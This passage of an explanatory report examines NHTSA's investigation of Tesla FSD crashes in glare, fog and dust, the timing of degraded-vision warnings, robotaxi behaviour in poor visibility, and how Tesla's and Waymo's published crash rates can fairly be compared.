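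Automatic braking has improved greatly since then. IIHS's *2022 Tesla Model 3* lists the camera-only car as "superior" in the institute's night-time pedestrian test, which shows that a car can brake well for pedestrians in the dark without radar or lidar. AAA and IIHS used different tests, so comparing their results does not give the exact size of the improvement.

Good results on a track may depend on the details of the test. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) notes that systems may still have trouble in low light and with pedestrians in high-visibility clothing. One possible reason for the trouble with clothing is that reflective strips shine so brightly in the headlights that the camera records a few bright bands instead of a person's outline. Another is that the training data may contain few pedestrians dressed this way.

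Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, who studied automatic braking for Transport Canada, point out that road conditions, lighting, sensors and brakes all limit how well a system can avoid crashes. On a slippery road, a car may detect a pedestrian in time and still be unable to stop. If a test records only whether the car hit the mannequin, its results can't distinguish this from a failure to detect the mannequin.

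A pass in the dark also says little about glare, where the problem is too much light, not too little.

Engineers could isolate the effect of radar or lidar by taking one car with all the sensors and training its driving software equally well with and without the extra sensor's data. Both versions would then drive towards the same obstacles in fog of measured density and glare of measured brightness. Some runs should have no obstacle, so that testers can count false alarms. Testers should also record when the car first detected each obstacle and how fast it was going, to tell poor perception from poor braking.

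One run in each condition would not be enough. If the car avoided the obstacle in 90% of foggy runs with cameras alone and 99% with radar added, the testers would need about 100 runs with each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Dongchedi and Rober attempted far fewer, but a carmaker could easily do that many. Tesla has not published the conditions of the comparison Karpathy described in 2022, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included fog or glare.

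## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes that happened while Teslas were using FSD in glare, fog or airborne dust, conditions that the agency's track tests leave out. The investigation began with four crashes and grew to nine. NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. The agency is not directly examining whether Tesla should have kept radar.

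### The fatal crash in Arizona

The most serious crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. The sun was low, and glare had already caused a collision between other cars. Johna Story, 71, got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around the crashed cars. A 2021 Model Y using FSD then hit her at high speed and killed her.

Arizona police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes, and the driver was not charged, according to CBS News. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes Story's death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation technology. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case ended in a 2026 settlement on undisclosed terms.

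NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because Tesla gives crash times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), as Electrek found when it traced another fatal crash. Five in the afternoon in Arizona is midnight UTC.

Tesla's safety case for driver assistance depends on the driver being able to take over when the cameras fail. In this crash, low sun affected both the cameras and the driver, so both may have failed for the same reason.

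Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system, the software that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA has not published Tesla's reason for starting the work.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA learned of the first four crashes through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) sets out the scope of the evaluation.

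On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it describes in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency closed the preliminary evaluation the same day with a second summary of the same title. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes, but NHTSA can also end one without asking for a recall.

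| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | PE24031 | EA26002 |
| Estimated cars | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model years | 2016 to 2024 | 2016 to 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | To react appropriately to reduced visibility | To detect degraded vision and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA identified seven of the nine crashes from media reports or reports filed under the order, and the other two from information Tesla provided. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related, but it has not added them to the nine.

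NHTSA narrowed the alleged defect between the two stages of its investigation. It now alleges that in poor visibility, FSD's degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Tesla might be able to fix this with the existing cameras if better software recognised poor visibility early enough and alerted the driver.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions the car's own equipment can correct, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on. The agency counts a crash if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before impact, even if the driver took over at the last moment.

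### How a car can tell that it cannot see

Degraded camera visibility is difficult to detect because an object that the cameras miss can look the same to the software as an empty road. The software therefore needs other evidence that the view is poor. It can check for large saturated patches in the image, or for low contrast where lane markings should be sharp. It can also track how far ahead it detects the road. If it could follow the lane markings for 100 metres a moment ago and now loses them after 30, something is probably blocking the view.

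The software then needs a threshold for how much degradation justifies a warning. Suppose it checks the view once a second and wrongly reports a problem in one of every 1,000 checks. The driver would get between three and four false warnings an hour and would soon learn to ignore them. Reducing the error rate to one in 100,000 would mean a false warning about every 28 hours. But with the same software, Tesla would have to require stronger evidence before each warning, so the system would miss more real degradation.

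Tesla has not published how its system makes this decision. In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test each one, and how often each gave correct warnings, gave false warnings and failed to warn when it should have.

The agency also asks whether the changes Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility have made the system miss more real problems. Owners who complained about phantom braking wanted fewer false alarms, but a system less sensitive to shadows and glare may also respond later when the cameras cannot see.

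### How early a warning has to come

Even a correct warning is useless if it comes too late. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the length of each step in the process:

- from the moment the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the alert
- from the alert until FSD switches itself off

The driver then needs time to look up, understand the problem and brake. The distance a car covers after the alert is:

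distance to stop = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

US road designers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react to something unexpected. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time. Hard braking on a dry road takes another 64 metres, so the car needs 139 metres to stop.

The table shows what happens if a stationary vehicle is ahead and the driver can only brake. The first column gives the time the car would take to reach the vehicle if it did not slow down.

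| Time left when the alert comes | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | Impact at 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | Impact at about 95 km/h |
| 4 seconds | Impact at about 59 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Car stops about 11 metres short |

An alert two seconds before impact makes no difference to a driver who takes longer than that to start braking. A very attentive driver might react in one second and reduce the speed considerably. A driver looking at a phone may need more than 2.5 seconds.

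The alert also doesn't identify what is ahead. If the sun is in the driver's eyes, as police said it was in Arizona, the driver may know that the cameras' view is poor but still not see the person in the road. The sensible response is to slow down at once, and the car can start slowing without waiting for the driver. At 20 metres per second, the same driver needs 79 metres to react and stop, compared with 139 metres at 30 metres per second.

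*NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, published on a site about bicycle law, calls sun glare more of an excuse than a cause, because any driver, human or machine, that cannot see must slow down enough to avoid whatever might be ahead. The article is right that glare does not make a collision unavoidable, but its argument is too simple for a motorway, where sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash.

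### What NHTSA found

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency has not published how many seconds of warning the driver had in each crash, but "immediately" suggests that the alerts belong near the top of the table above, where they would have helped very little.

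While reviewing Tesla's answers, NHTSA found additional crashes in similar conditions where FSD again did not detect that poor visibility had degraded its cameras' view, or did not warn the driver early enough. In every one of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

According to Tesla's analysis, the update it began developing in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of impact rather than prevented the crash.

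In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. But the agency said the available data raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", so the investigation also covers the newer software.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD. NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period.

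By late September 2025, NHTSA had also opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports of crashes several months or more after they happened, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

### The July 2026 demand for documents

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for the test records and technical reports behind the document, and for any emails and meeting notes about it.

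The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown but guesses at them from the title. The title does not show what Tesla tested, which radar it used or what its engineers concluded, so the document is not yet evidence for or against radar.

NHTSA also asks about direct photon count, Tesla's use of raw camera readings to deal with glare. For each crash, Tesla must assess whether the technique would have improved detection and the car's response. It must also say whether it changed the threshold for warnings because of the technique. Fewer warnings would be appropriate if the cameras can now see through more glare, but if Tesla overestimated the improvement, the car would drive on in conditions it could not handle.

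In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to see the studies and measurements behind that decision. Tesla may have wanted to avoid frequent alarms, which annoy drivers and can make them ignore all alarms. But a silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen, and any delay in noticing it adds to the reaction time. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 30 metres during each second of delay. The change came after the Arizona crash, so it cannot have contributed to Story's death.

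NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk. For each one, Tesla must say whether it matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests or on the road. The agency also asks whether the statement implies more capability than the system has. Two of the statements concern visibility:

- Tesla wrote on X that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions".
- Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

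In another post, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso with FSD on and moving the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach. That driver would probably need much longer than 2.5 seconds to take over, so a warning system designed for someone with hands near the wheel would not give them enough time.

The agency had raised a similar concern in 2025. In an email to Tesla, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, objected to a feature that appeared to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. She worried that it would encourage people to rely too much on a system that needs constant supervision.

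### Tesla's answers and its defence

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week before, Tesla asked for more time on eight requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day, extending the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon count and the details of each crash. Tesla's explanations of the alert change and of its public statements were still due in August.

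In early December 2026, there was still no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or an end to the investigation. Tesla may well have answered in private. It had already asked NHTSA to keep earlier submissions confidential, including data it submitted in December 2025 on 22 incidents and in March 2026 on eight more. Both times, Tesla argued that releasing the data would reveal details of its software and of how it investigates crashes. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking Tesla's account of the crashes.

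Tesla's basic defence is that FSD (Supervised) cannot drive the car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. Drivers can usually see fog or a low sun without being told, so Tesla can fairly argue that someone who keeps driving at full speed into blinding glare bears much of the responsibility, even if the car gives no alert.

The weakness in this defence is that the driver cannot see what the cameras see. A car may handle glare well when the sun is slightly to one side but fail when it is straight ahead. After many successful drives, the owner has little reason to expect the failure. NHTSA suggested in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for deciding when conditions were suitable for FSD. A clear, early alert would give drivers information they do not otherwise have.

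Tesla also says it has improved the cars. Besides the degradation detection update and photon count, it listed better camera cleaning and better handling of blocked views in its December 2024 release notes for FSD 13.2.1. On the April 2026 earnings call, Musk said that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that NHTSA's filings concerned older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. TTNews reported the remarks as meaning that Tesla had changed the cameras on older cars.

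Musk may have been referring to the front camera housing, which Tesla sealed in January 2026. The seal would help where a film inside the glass scatters sunlight, but not with fog or dust outside the car. NHTSA has extended the investigation to 2026 models, so it does not treat the problem as limited to older cars. This does not show that the newer cars have the defect, and Tesla's improvements may work.

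### How much nine crashes can prove

Crash investigations are useful for learning how a system fails, because engineers can compare the camera images, the software's decisions and the driver's actions second by second and work out which step came too late. NHTSA found that poor visibility can cause both FSD's perception and the software meant to monitor it to fail. This would be a hazard even if FSD had a good average safety record, because the failure is most likely to occur when the driver also has trouble seeing.

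The nine crashes cannot be used to estimate how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because NHTSA collected only cases that ended in a crash. Drives in which FSD warned the driver in time are missing. If FSD drove into 1,000 dangerous patches of fog and handled 990 correctly, an investigator might see only the few failures that ended in a crash.

NHTSA would need to know the distance driven in poor visibility to calculate a crash rate. In April 2026 Elluswamy said that customers had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD, according to EVWire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026). Nine crashes over that distance would be about one per 1.1 billion miles, but most of those miles were probably in good visibility. If 1% involved glare, fog or dust, the rate in those conditions would be about one per 11 million miles. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real share, and both rates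 would be too low if any crashes went unreported.

The findings also do not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar might have helped in those where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, because it works in glare and dust and tracks moving vehicles well. It is less clear that radar would have helped in the Arizona crash, because older automotive radars often had trouble telling a stopped vehicle from a harmless object, and a person reflects radio waves more weakly than a car does. The 2021 Model Y in that crash may have had a radar, since Tesla removed it from the model partway through that year, but FSD relied only on cameras.

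NHTSA has asked for any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before or after dropping radar, and for any comparisons between versions of the system. This evidence could help settle the question. A useful comparison would include how fast each version drove, because a camera-only car that slowed down might avoid a crash that a faster car with radar would not.

### Poor visibility without a driver

Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi has no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Passengers can't take over after a warning, so the car has to do everything that Tesla expects an owner to do after an alert.

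In May 2025, a month before Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, NHTSA asked the company how a robotaxi would respond when it reached the limits of its system and how it would come to a stable stop (*Information Request ID PE24031-02*, 2025). It also asked whether Tesla would treat poor visibility at the start of a ride differently from poor visibility that developed during it.

The start of a ride is the easier case, because the car can refuse the trip or wait. During a ride, it has to recognise the danger before reaching it. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 108 km/h approaches a dust cloud where visibility is only 50 metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes hard, it needs 79 metres to stop. If it enters the cloud without slowing and a stopped car appears 50 metres ahead, it will hit that car at about 73 km/h, even with the same reaction time and braking.

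The highest speed from which the car can stop within 50 metres is about 23 metres per second. Slowing to that speed takes about 77 metres with moderate braking, including the reaction time. The software therefore has to recognise the cloud from at least 77 metres away and slow down for it, even though it has not detected an obstacle.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because a car that stops in its lane in fog may be hit from behind. To pull over, it must use the same impaired cameras to find a clear space at the side of the road. It could also use a map and its last clear images, but neither would show a person who has just stepped onto the hard shoulder. A remote operator could help choose a route or close a road to the fleet, but an operator who sees only through the car's cameras may not be able to see the obstacle either.

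MarketBeat reported that Musk said in April 2026 that many of the remaining limits on Tesla's robotaxi service were matters of convenience, such as cars that become too cautious and get stuck. That may be true in clear weather, but making the cars less cautious could also make them less safe in fog. Tesla would have to test such changes in poor visibility before using them in those conditions.

Musk also said on that call that Tesla would release unsupervised FSD to customers one area at a time. He gave difficult weather as one reason, according to EVWire's transcript. Limiting where and when the cars drive is a sensible precaution that would reduce how often they encounter sudden fog or dust.

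Tesla has not made public how its robotaxis handle such conditions. The company asked NHTSA to keep all its answers about the Austin service confidential, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025). NHTSA sent further questions in July 2025, and its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that Tesla answered them but that no public version of the answers exists.

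## Crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's fleets

To work out how often a fleet crashes, you need a count of its crashes and the distance its cars drove.

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles driven by owners using FSD (Supervised) in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), published in Brad Munchen's newsletter Motorhead, reports 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles that Tesla's robotaxis drove without a safety monitor on board. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

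Supervised FSD in owners' cars has 0.19 crashes per million miles, and Tesla's robotaxis have about 12. The two counts use very different definitions of a crash, so the roughly 60-fold difference doesn't measure their relative danger.

| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxis, no monitor | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | about 4.4 billion | nearly 2 million | 271.3 million |
| Published or counted to | February 2026 | September 2026 | June 2026 |
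| Crashes | 830 major | 24 of any severity | about 180 with an injury |
| Compared with | Teslas driven by hand, and a US average | no published comparison | human drivers in the same areas |
| Compiled by | Tesla | Motorhead, from reports to NHTSA | Waymo, from reports to NHTSA |

### What counts as a crash

A robotaxi operator has to report very minor events. Waymo describes the threshold as any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. In 41% of its reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour. The event counts as a crash with an injury because one rider alleged that they had sought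 medical care.

Tesla's count of major collisions under supervised FSD leaves out nearly all such events, because it includes only crashes in which an airbag deploys. Statistics on human drivers fall in between. They come mostly from police reports, and NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries are never reported to police.

Crashes are also easily confused with crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

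### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo avoids the worst of these problems by comparing only crashes that both sides record fairly reliably.

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

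The human figures come from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, and they exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which makes a large difference because people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets Waymo uses in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Waymo also raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the figure would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74%, down from 82%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. It therefore shows that Waymo's cars are safer than ordinary traffic, but doesn't establish whether they are safer than a careful, sober driver.

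The serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the Waymo rate, about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, is far below the human rate of 0.21. The Waymo count could rise a little, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

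Waymo (2026) released these figures on 24 September. The company's researchers have published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The reviewers did not check the newest figures, but anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

In a study of about 50 million Waymo miles, the insurance institute IIHS also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. But Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, so a city's result may depend on which crashes a study counts.

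The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

It is harder to tell how much lidar contributes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, 96% fewer than the roughly 404 expected. With any adequate set of sensors, a computer would avoid many of the expected crashes by never speeding, driving drunk or running a red light. Rear-end crashes were only 48% below the expected number, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver approaching too fast from behind.

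### Failures that lidar did not prevent

Waymo has recalled its software several times, each time fixing the cars with an update. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an odd angle. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and recalled 444 cars. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at low speed because the software had given the pole a low "damage score". The company recalled 672 cars after that crash.

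In both cases the car had detected the object. The software had to detect the truck before it could predict its movement, even incorrectly, and more precise distance measurements would not have corrected the score it gave the pole.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars over collisions with gates and chains. Perception problems may have contributed, since a chain is thin and reflects few laser pulses. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Stopping for a school bus requires interpreting its stop arm and flashing lights, which lidar can't do.

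Crash rates don't include failures that cause no collision. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, two US senators cited officials who said that five Waymos had blocked emergency workers during a shooting. Such a delay could lead to a death without changing the crash rate.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough. If deaths occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of having none is:

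chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than a given rate, this chance has to be 5% or less at that rate. That requires:

miles = 3.0 / death rate

A figure often used for US driving is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. The US rate has been somewhat higher in the 2020s, and at 1.2 the fleet would need 250 million miles. Measured against the 1.09 rate, a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two would need about 580 million, even if another driver caused the deaths.

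Showing that a fleet is safer than average takes much more driving. If its true death rate were 20% below the national average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it would need to drive about 7 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing the difference. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately and says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The national average is also a poor match for robotaxis because it includes rural roads and motorways.

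Tesla owners had driven nearly 10 billion miles on FSD by April 2026, which is enough to measure a death rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would produce about 109 deaths. But Tesla's safety figures cover major and minor collisions, not deaths.

### Tesla's claim that FSD is many times safer

Tesla published its first detailed safety figures in November 2025, a few weeks after Waymo's co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana called on companies to release more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla's executives had already claimed much more than those figures could support. The chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and the chair of the board repeated the claim to shareholders.

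With 830 major collisions, chance adds little uncertainty to the rate. The 95% interval is about 7% either side, or one collision every 5.0 to 5.7 million miles. Tesla's choice of drivers, cars and crashes to compare with FSD matters more.

Tesla calculates the US average by dividing the miles travelled by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. In many of those vehicles no airbag deployed, and some were only slightly damaged. A car towed with a broken wheel and intact airbags is therefore included in the figure for human drivers but would be left out of the one for FSD. Tesla argues that, of the federal databases it considered, the one it used is closest in severity to its own count. The senators reply that federal data also have a separate category for airbag deployments, which would have been a fairer match.

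The definition of a crash can greatly change the crash rate. In Waymo's human benchmark, the same drivers have 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles if an airbag deployment in any vehicle counts, but 1.06 if only deployments in their own vehicle count.

Vehicle age also skews the comparison in Tesla's favour. Vehicles on North American roads are 12.6 years old on average, and many lack automatic braking. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, calls Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

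A better comparison is between Teslas running FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies the company prepared to win approval in Europe, compares them by type of road, using North American data from 2025. Its FSD data comes only from cars with the HW4 computer. Active safety features are aids such as automatic braking and lane departure warnings.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD's major collisions, against manual Teslas with active safety | Against manual Teslas without it |
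|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 69% lower | 90% lower |
| Urban collector (busy town streets) | 22% | 33% | 50% lower | 74% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 40% lower | 71% lower |

On these figures, FSD is about three times as safe as manually driven Teslas with modern safety features on arterial roads, and 1.7 times as safe on local streets. The advantage reaches ten times only against old Teslas on arterial roads. In the same figures, manually driven old Teslas have two to three times as many major collisions as manually driven newer ones, so much of the "10x" is not due to FSD.

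In the table, highways also make up the remaining 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles, and they usually have fewer crashes per mile. If people and FSD both had 0.1 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.4 on other roads, FSD's overall rate would be 0.21 and the human rate 0.26. FSD would look 20% safer just because owners use it more on highways. Separating the results by road type, as Tesla does here, removes most of this bias.

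Tesla acknowledges that these fleet comparisons do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or how difficult the driving is. If an owner turns FSD off in heavy snow, for example, those dangerous miles count as manual driving, which can bias the comparison in FSD's favor.

The largest complication is that a driver supervises FSD and can correct its mistakes. If FSD made a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles and the driver caught 99 out of 100, the car would crash once every 5 million miles, about the rate Tesla reports. A system that made a mistake every 500,000 miles, with drivers who caught nine out of ten, would have the same crash rate. Without a driver, the first system would crash ten times as often as the second. Tesla's rate measures a person and FSD working together, so it is very weak evidence of how safe the camera-only system would be without a driver.

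A driver who takes over more than five seconds before a crash can also change how Tesla classifies it, because Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. Most emergencies are over within five seconds, so Tesla's shorter window probably removes few crashes from FSD's total, but those it removes may be added to the total for manual driving.

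Tesla also offers European regulators weaker evidence. Its engineers drove over 793,000 miles on FSD in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla blamed on the system. Even so, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such collisions is one per 265,000 miles. A Tesla policy manager also told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives. The figure is based on US data and the assumption that a Tesla running FSD replaces every vehicle, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

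Tesla's like-for-like figures are reasonable evidence that attentive owners using FSD have fewer serious crashes than owners driving by hand, but they don't support a tenfold advantage over human drivers in comparable cars.

### The senators' request for proof

In May 2026 a Reuters investigation found that Tesla was exaggerating its safety claims. *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* (Kirkham, 2026) reports that Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal then asked NHTSA to examine the claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), the senators ask whether NHTSA has checked the claims or requested the data behind them, and whether Tesla's system misses crashes that destroy the car's communications equipment. Tesla says that poor mobile coverage and damage can stop it from recording some events.

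The senators want carmakers to report how far their cars drive, on which roads and in what conditions. NHTSA currently receives crash reports without mileage. It describes them as an early warning of defects, not a way to rank companies. The senators asked NHTSA for answers by 6 July 2026, but it does not appear to have replied publicly.

Without mileage data, even a large change in crash counts is hard to interpret. Motorhead found that crashes with airbag deployments involving Tesla's driver assistance rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, more than two and a half times the figure for the same months of 2025. Motorhead concludes that FSD is becoming less safe. But owners were also driving many more miles on FSD, and more of them in cities, where crashes are more common, so the crash counts alone can't show whether FSD itself became less safe.

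### Why outsiders cannot trace crashes to the cameras

Tesla also redacts the narrative, the part that describes what happened, in its crash reports on driver-assistance systems. It files about 85% of the US industry's reports on such systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla also hides the software version and whether the car was on a road its system was designed for. Tesla calls this confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

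Tesla's owners probably use driver assistance far more than other carmakers' customers do, and its cars send crash data automatically. Its large share of the crash reports is therefore not evidence that its system is dangerous.

Journalists at Electrek have identified some of the fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, time and speed, with local news. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more in November.

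Two of the crashes show what the redactions hide. In October 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway at night, and a truck hit it. Later that month, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both drivers died. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla's filings list driver assistance as engaged and the cars' speed as zero.

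The cameras may have caused a false alarm. But Tesla also designs FSD to slow to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings to take over, so if the driver had fallen asleep or become ill, the car might have stopped as intended, though in a dangerous place. A mechanical fault is also possible. These explanations call for different remedies, and an outsider cannot tell which is correct without the narrative or the car's data.

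Tesla's robotaxi reports disclose more, as the Dallas pothole case shows. But even that public summary doesn't show whether the cameras missed the pothole or the software treated it as safe to drive over.

### The crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service started with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor. It had reported 14 crashes by February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead counts 43 crashes through the end of September, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor happened between May and September.

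For a distance of 2 million miles, the rate without monitors is:

24 / 2 = 12 crashes per million miles

Chance affects a count this small. The usual 95% interval for a Poisson count (a count of events that happen independently at a steady average rate) includes every average that fits the observed number reasonably well. If the true average were 15.4 crashes, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or more. If it were 35.7, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing 24 or fewer. Dividing both by 2 million miles gives:

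**7.7 to 17.9 crashes per million miles**

That is one crash every 56,000 to 130,000 miles. This range accounts only for random variation in the number of crashes, not for possible error in the mileage. Motorhead doesn't show where its mileage figure comes from, and if the cars had driven 1.5 million miles, the rate would be 16 crashes per million miles.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so whether the claim is true depends on what Tesla counts as "notable".

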